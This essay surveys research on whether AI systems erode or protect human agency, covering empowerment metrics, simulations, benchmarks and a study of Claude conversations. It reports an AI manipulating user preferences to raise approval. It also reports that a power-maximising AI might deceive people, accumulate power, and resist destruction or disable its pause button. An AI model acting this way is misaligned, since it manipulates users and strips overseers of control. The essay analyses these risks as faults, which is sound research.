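Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that the goal needs to include human agency separately, because an AI that only does what people intend may wear down their agency. This could happen because intentions can change. For example, an AI that is scored on whether people approve of its recommendations can raise its score by finding better recommendations, or by influencing people to want simpler and more predictable things. The second may be easier if the original problem is hard, and it doesn't require the AI to lie, seek power or misunderstand anyone.

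People might still feel in control as an AI reduced their real influence. Psychologists find that people feel in control of an action when its result matches what they expected or intended. That feeling is a poor guide to where the intention came from, so asking people whether they feel in control is not a good test of how much influence they have.

### A simulation of narrowing choices

In Mitelut and colleagues' simulations, a person chooses at random among four actions 10,000 times while an AI watches and keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. The actions pay 1, 4, 10 and 100 points, with chances of 100, 25, 10 and 1 per cent, so each is worth one point on average. Over ten runs, the four actions had the highest estimate 23, 28, 31 and 18 per cent of the time. The AI therefore developed preferences among equally good actions, just because some pay more irregularly than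 others.

In a further simulation, the person's own valuations drifted at random and affected what the person chose. Without an AI, the person regularly chose all four actions. The researchers then added an AI that recommended whichever action the person seemed to value most, and gave each recommendation a small effect on that valuation, 1/200 the size of the random influences. By the end, the person almost always chose the same action. An AI given only the original valuations also narrowed the person's choices, but less. A hard limit on how far the AI could shift a valuation kept the choices much more even.

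Such a small push matters because it is always in the same direction, while random influences largely cancel out. After 10,000 random steps of size 1, a valuation is typically about 100 away from where it started. A steady push of 1/200 per step adds 50 over the same number of steps, and from then on it grows faster than the random drift.

The result depends on assuming that recommendations change what people value and that nothing, such as boredom or a friend's advice, pulls them back. Still, the simulation shows a real problem for an AI that aims to satisfy preferences. By the end, the person was receiving much more reward, as measured by their changed valuations, than they would have without the AI. A satisficing AI would count this as success. Extrapolated preferences would reveal a problem only if the person would reject the influence on reflection.

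### Adding agency to what the AI maximises

Mitelut and colleagues define agency as having several worthwhile goals to choose from and being able to achieve them. Let f(g) be the value of a goal g to a person, taking into account both how much it would contribute to their well-being and how able they are to achieve it. The AI then scores the effect of an action a on the person's agency as

K(a) = Σ U(g, a) × f(g after a)

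The sum covers all the person's goals. The weight U is 1 if the goal keeps or gains value, and another number, ζ, if it loses value. The AI chooses the action that maximises expected human approval plus K, and K can include everyone the action affects.

The weight ζ is meant to stop large gains in one goal from offsetting the complete loss of others, but as written it can't do this. Suppose Ana could pursue music, medicine or teaching, with values of 5, 4 and 3, and some advice would raise music to 12 and reduce the other two to 0. K is 12 before and after the advice, because multiplying 0 by ζ still gives 0. Subtracting a point for every point that a goal loses would fix this, since the advice would then score 12 − 7 = 5.

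The definition also requires someone to judge which goals are worthwhile, and the AI has to predict how its actions will affect everyone's later choices. Mitelut and colleagues accept that an exact calculation may be impossible, and suggest instead checking each recommendation against a list of basic rights, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This check would rule out slavery, but it might not stop an AI from gradually talking Ana out of medicine.

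### Counting the futures a person can bring about

Another approach measures agency without deciding which goals are good. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced a quantity called empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions determine what happens next:

E = max [H(S) − H(S given A)]

A is what the person does over the next few steps, and S is the state of the world afterwards. H measures uncertainty in bits, so H(S) is high when many futures are possible, and H(S given A) is the uncertainty that remains once the person has acted. The maximum is over all the ways of assigning probabilities to the available actions. If k actions lead with certainty to k different states, empowerment is log₂ k.

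Suppose Ana stands on a grid and can stay where she is or move one square up, down, left or right.

| Situation | Squares where she may end up | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of an open grid | 5 | 2.32 |
| Corner of the grid | 3 | 1.58 |
| Boxed in on all sides | 1 | 0 |
| A machine carries her to one of five squares at random | 5 | 0 |

The machine leaves five futures open but gives Ana no influence over which one happens. A robot whose goal was to empower her would move the boxes or stop the machine, without needing to know where she wanted to go.

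Du and colleagues applied this idea in *AvE* (2020), short for "assistance via empowerment", because an assistant that guesses a person's goal may guess wrongly and get in the way. In their example, heavy objects block a hallway. The assistant clears a path and lets the person walk, instead of carrying them to wherever it thinks they are going. Du and colleagues also tested the method with real people.

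Empowerment is hard to compute, so Du and colleagues estimated it from how widely a person's final positions would vary if the person acted at random. In 2024 Myers and colleagues used machine learning to estimate it in larger environments. They also connected it to people's success in achieving goals, and *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) adapts that result. Under certain assumptions, including that a person is more likely to take actions that serve their goal, the average reward across possible goals is at least proportional to the square root of empowerment. Quadrupling empowerment therefore only doubles the guaranteed reward. Because the guarantee is an average, someone could do well on most possible goals but badly on the one they have.

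Myers and colleagues measured *effective empowerment*, which is based on the actions a person tends to take instead of the best possible mix. This causes a problem when people have settled habits. If Ana could go anywhere but always chooses to stay at home, her effective empowerment is zero because her actions never vary, the same as if someone had locked her in. An AI that tried to raise it might disturb a life she had freely chosen.

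*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to a language model that helps people write code. The model helps the programmer reach the points where there is a real decision to make, which it finds using its uncertainty about what comes next. This suits programming because much of the code between decisions is routine, but it is less clear what counts as routine in planning a career or a marriage.

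### Empowering one person at another's expense

An assistant that empowers its user can make other people less able to act. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues tested this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), using simulated five-by-five grids containing a user, a bystander, an assistant and movable boxes. They trained some assistants to increase the user's effective empowerment and others to work out the user's goal and help with it. For each type of assistant, the table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

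| What the assistant can do | Assistant empowers the user | Assistant works out the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

None of the assistants had any reason to harm the bystander, but some stood on its goal or in a narrow passage they had built. Being able to freeze people most affected the assistants that worked out the user's goal. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowering assistants already expected the bystander to move around at random, so they had less reason to stop it.

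In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because freeing it would not help the user. A random assistant sometimes frees the bystander by accident, so the study's disempowerment percentages include this failure to help as well as interference.

The researchers then trained assistants to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where helping only the user had disempowered the bystander, the new goal increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of them and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned less reward as a result. An AI that serves a whole population needs a rule for weighing such gains and losses, and simply adding up empowerment would let it give a few people enormous power while leaving others with none.

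### Softly maximising everyone's power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose such a rule. Their AI does not try to find out what anyone wants. It considers a wide range of goals a person might have, estimates how likely the person would be to achieve each one if they tried, and calculates

X = Σ p(g)²

W = log₂ X

Here p(g) is the person's chance of achieving goal g. X is roughly the number of goals the person can reliably achieve, and W is the person's power in bits. Squaring the probabilities gives less weight to goals the person can't reliably achieve. For example, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has X = 2 and one bit of power, while someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible results in total, has X = 4 × 0.25 = 1 and no power.

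The estimates allow for human mistakes, which helps answer the objection that an AI could maximise agency by offering endless options. Suppose Ana is about 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other particular option. The more options she has, the more often she picks the wrong one.

| Options | Chance that she picks the one she wants | Her power in bits | Empowerment if she made no mistakes |
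|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 2% | −1.4 | 10.0 |

An AI using Heitzig and Potham's measure would offer her 19 options, while one that assumed she made no mistakes would keep adding more. But the measure does not distinguish between good options and trivial ones. If the AI's list of possible goals includes every brand of toothpaste, 19 brands count for as much as 19 careers. Heitzig and Potham's later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, suggests giving more weight to goals the AI thinks people actually have. This would make the options more useful but also bring back the risk of misjudging what people want.

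#### How the proposal treats inequality

To combine people's power, the AI adds up 1/X for everyone and tries to keep the total low. If Ana and Ben each have two options, the total is ½ + ½ = 1. If Ana loses one of her options, her 1/X rises to 1, so the total stays above 1 however many options the AI gives Ben. Heitzig and Potham want this protection for a person's last real choice and compare it to minimal individual rights.

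The protection fails when more people benefit. If Chloe also has two options, the total starts at 1.5. Taking one from Ana and giving Ben and Chloe 100 each reduces it to 1.02, so the AI would accept the exchange. The later paper proves more generally that if the AI adds up 1/X^ξ instead of 1/X, a person's last choice is safe against any gains to k other people as long as k is no more than 2^ξ − 1. To protect one person against the combined gains of eight billion others, ξ has to be about 33. At that value, the AI would give almost no weight to anyone except the people with the least power.

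The AI also prefers people's power to stay fairly steady over time, so it has less reason to take away their choices now in order to give them more later.

#### Why the maximum is soft

Heitzig and Potham expect their measure of people's power to miss subtle but important parts of it, which a full maximiser might then destroy. Their AI therefore chooses actions at random, but strongly favours those that score well. It calculates a long-term shortfall in people's power for each action, and chooses the action with probability proportional to 1/shortfall^β. In their experiment, β was 5, so an action with half the shortfall of another was 32 times as likely to be chosen.

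This is not very soft, because with only those two actions, the AI picks the better one 97 per cent of the time. If the list contains one good action and a thousand with twice its shortfall, the AI picks one of the worse actions 97 per cent of the time. As with a random satisficer, the result depends on how someone lists the actions. A quantilizer's base distribution deals with this problem, but the power measure has no equivalent.

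In the experiment, a robot shared a grid with a person whose way was blocked by a locked door. The robot did not know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. That is promising for a robot with no instructions to help with any particular goal, but the grid was tiny and contained only one person.

#### Expected side effects

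Heitzig and Potham work out how such an AI would behave in simple situations. It would often make binding promises about how it will respond to people, because people can achieve more when they know what it will do. This gives it a reason to provide the kind of stable rules that Yudkowsky wanted. It would also check before obeying. In the later paper's example, where a person makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time, the AI does best to ask for confirmation once.

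Other expected behaviour is less welcome. The AI might deceive people about one another if false beliefs helped them to cooperate. It might gain more power than it gives, for instance by making discoveries that only it can use. It would usually let people pause it, but would probably stop them from destroying it, because that would end its help for good. If it thought its help was valuable enough, it might disable the pause button too. An AI that maximises human power can therefore have the familiar reason to resist being switched off, which is a serious fault for people who want control over the AI itself.

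### Whether present AI systems support agency

Developers train today's chatbots mainly to be helpful, and the training goal includes no measure of human power. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 25 language models support their users' agency. A language model wrote 500 test messages for each of six kinds of behaviour, and another scored the models' answers by deducting points for specific faults.

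| Behaviour | What a good answer does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guides the user without giving the answer | 33.5% |
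| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to act as, say, the user's partner | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial missing information | 24.2% |

No developer's models did well on everything. Anthropic's models scored highest overall and on leaving decisions to users, with 59.5 per cent against 17.8 per cent for xAI's, but they scored lowest on respecting unusual values. Newer models were not consistently better. Twelve of the older ones scored under 10 per cent on asking clarifying questions, while GPT-5 and three others of its generation scored between 62 and 81 per cent. But Anthropic's scores on social boundaries fell from around 90 per cent with Claude 3.5 to between 12 and 24 per cent with Claude 4.

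These scores depend on debatable judgements about what agency requires. When 468 people rated 900 of the answers, the scoring model's ratings matched their average moderately well, and better than individual raters' scores matched one another. The tests consist of single messages, so they can't detect influence that builds up over months. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against treating the scores as a target.

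*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a newer test, found similar weaknesses. Models scored relatively low on user agency, particularly those that took over planning the user might want to do. Every model failed one category of planning, though the researchers think this may be partly due to a fault in their scoring.

#### What happens in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time. The researchers used language models to look for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values.

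Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, though that would be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software. Some people asked Claude to write all their messages to a partner and sent them unchanged. In 0.018 per cent of conversations, users showed signs of having acted against their own values. One, for example, regretted sending a message and wrote that "it wasn't me". The true figure is probably higher, because most people who regret something don't return to tell the chatbot.

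Users gave conversations with a moderate or severe risk better ratings than average. Ratings fell well below average only when people showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own. People who had come to believe something false still gave high ratings. User approval is therefore a poor proxy for agency, as we would expect from Mitelut and colleagues' argument. An AI that aimed for a satisfactory approval rating could reach it while making people worse at running their lives.

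Training on approval does not always make the problem worse, though. Sharma and colleagues generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, and used a model of human preferences to choose among them. Choosing from more answers barely changed the share of disempowering replies. They also found that risky conversations became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but could not tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of conversation people chose to rate had changed.

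People still seem to direct most of their conversations with AI. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified about 250,000 chatbot conversations and found that the human led in 72 per cent, while the AI worked largely alone in 18.2 per cent. But someone can direct an AI and still lose the ability to manage without it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes randomised trials by Liu and colleagues in which people practised fractions with an AI assistant, which the researchers then removed without warning. Those people solved 57 per cent of the test problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had the assistant.

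### People who want to hand over decisions

People may have good reasons to let an AI decide. Someone who hates paperwork loses little by never doing a tax return again. Sharma and colleagues distinguish deferring to an AI from being disempowered by it, and they don't count every lost skill as a loss of power. People with satellite navigation, for example, can manage without knowing how to steer by the stars. In their view, deference is harmful when it leads people to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that don't fit their values.

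HumanAgencyBench is stricter. In its tests of important decisions, users ask the model to decide for them, often giving reasons such as stress, and the model loses points if it agrees. This is sensible for a chatbot that knows someone only from a single message, but it would be overprotective in an AI that knew a person well and had a long record of good advice.

Mitelut and colleagues consider the objection that giving up agency for safety is natural, as when single cells joined into larger organisms, or when people accept limits on their freedom in order to live in cities. They reply that someone would have to decide for everyone else that the exchange was acceptable. They also doubt that it could ever be safe to hand nearly all control to an AI whose abilities keep growing.

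Their reply is a strong argument against permanently transferring power over everyone, but a weak one against Ana letting an AI do her taxes. The important difference is whether people can take the decision back. An AI that protected this ability could let Ana delegate almost anything, but it would have to make sure she still knew enough to notice when something went wrong.

### Whether humans should be in charge at all

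A more radical objection is that humans are unfit to run the world. They start wars, neglect future generations and often fail to do what they think best. On this view, a good future requires strict limits on human agency, and an AI that gave people more power would only help them do more damage. Supporters of agency concede part of this. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that supporting a user's agency can be very harmful if the user wants to attack computer systems or make biological weapons. Mitelut and colleagues allow that AIs might be safer if they chose people's goals for them than if they pursued the goals people chose.

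Protecting everyone's agency already requires limits on each person's agency. Someone who releases a plague takes away other people's choices, so Heitzig and Potham's AI would be very reluctant to provide the means. The objection therefore depends on the further claim that people should not have the final say even where they are not destroying one another's freedom.

Human error alone does not justify taking control away from people, because people can correct their mistakes. Suppose people get a major decision right 60 per cent of the time and an AI gets it right 90 per cent of the time. If the AI's decision is permanent but people can recognise a failure and try again up to twice more, people succeed about 94 per cent of the time. This assumes that their attempts are independent and that they survive the failures. For a decision that nobody can reverse, such as whether to launch nuclear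 weapons, the AI's 90 per cent would be better. Human error is therefore a much stronger reason for firm limits on irreversible acts than for taking control away from people in general.

The designers of a ruling AI would also be human. If people are too foolish or selfish to govern themselves, they may well be too foolish or selfish to choose their ruler's values, and they would have no chance to correct a bad choice.

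### A floor for agency instead of a maximum

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* briefly mentions that an AI could treat human power as a requirement instead of something to maximise. The AI would pursue another goal while ensuring that people's long-term power never decreased, or never fell below its starting level. The paper warns that sometimes no plan may meet the requirement. In a SatisfIA design, a minimum level of power could be added to the aspiration.

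A floor on human agency would suit people who want to hand over some decisions, since the AI could let them do so as long as they kept enough control. It would also remove the incentive to keep adding options. But if the AI maximises its other goal, it may remove choices that get in the way and meet the floor with trivial ones. An AI that maximised health, for example, might take away dangerous hobbies and unhealthy careers, then add more brands of toothpaste. Setting a threshold for the other goal too would help, because the AI would have less to gain from such trades.

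The floor has to apply to each person, since the average could be high enough even if some people had no power. It also has to account for risk. A plan with an even chance of leaving someone with 10 bits of power or none averages 5 bits, so it would pass a floor of 5. The later paper's formula penalises risk, so with its settings for uncertainty and inequality all at 1, the same plan counts as only about 1 bit and fails.

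A floor set at each person's present level of power would protect a dictator's power along with everyone else's. Setting the same floor for everyone would avoid this, but it would let the AI reduce the power of anyone above it. Designers could require a good reason for any such reduction, such as bringing someone else up to the floor.

It also matters whether the AI counts what people can do with its help or without it. If it counts its own help, switching it off could push people below the floor, which gives it a reason to resist. If it counts only what people could do without it, a shutdown doesn't lower the count, so an AI that has already met the requirement has no reason on that account to prevent one. A maximiser would still have a reason, because it could always teach people something more. Counting only what people can do without the AI would also detect the kind of loss that appeared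 in the fractions trials. But people may reasonably want to depend on an AI for things they could never do alone, such as curing a rare disease, so this floor has to cover basic control over their lives and not everything the AI makes possible.

Someone must still choose how high to set the floor on human agency. If it is too low, people keep only trivial choices, and if it is too high, the AI may be unable to prevent serious harm. The floor should also protect people's ability to change it. Otherwise an AI could leave everyone with plenty of options but no say in where the floor is set.
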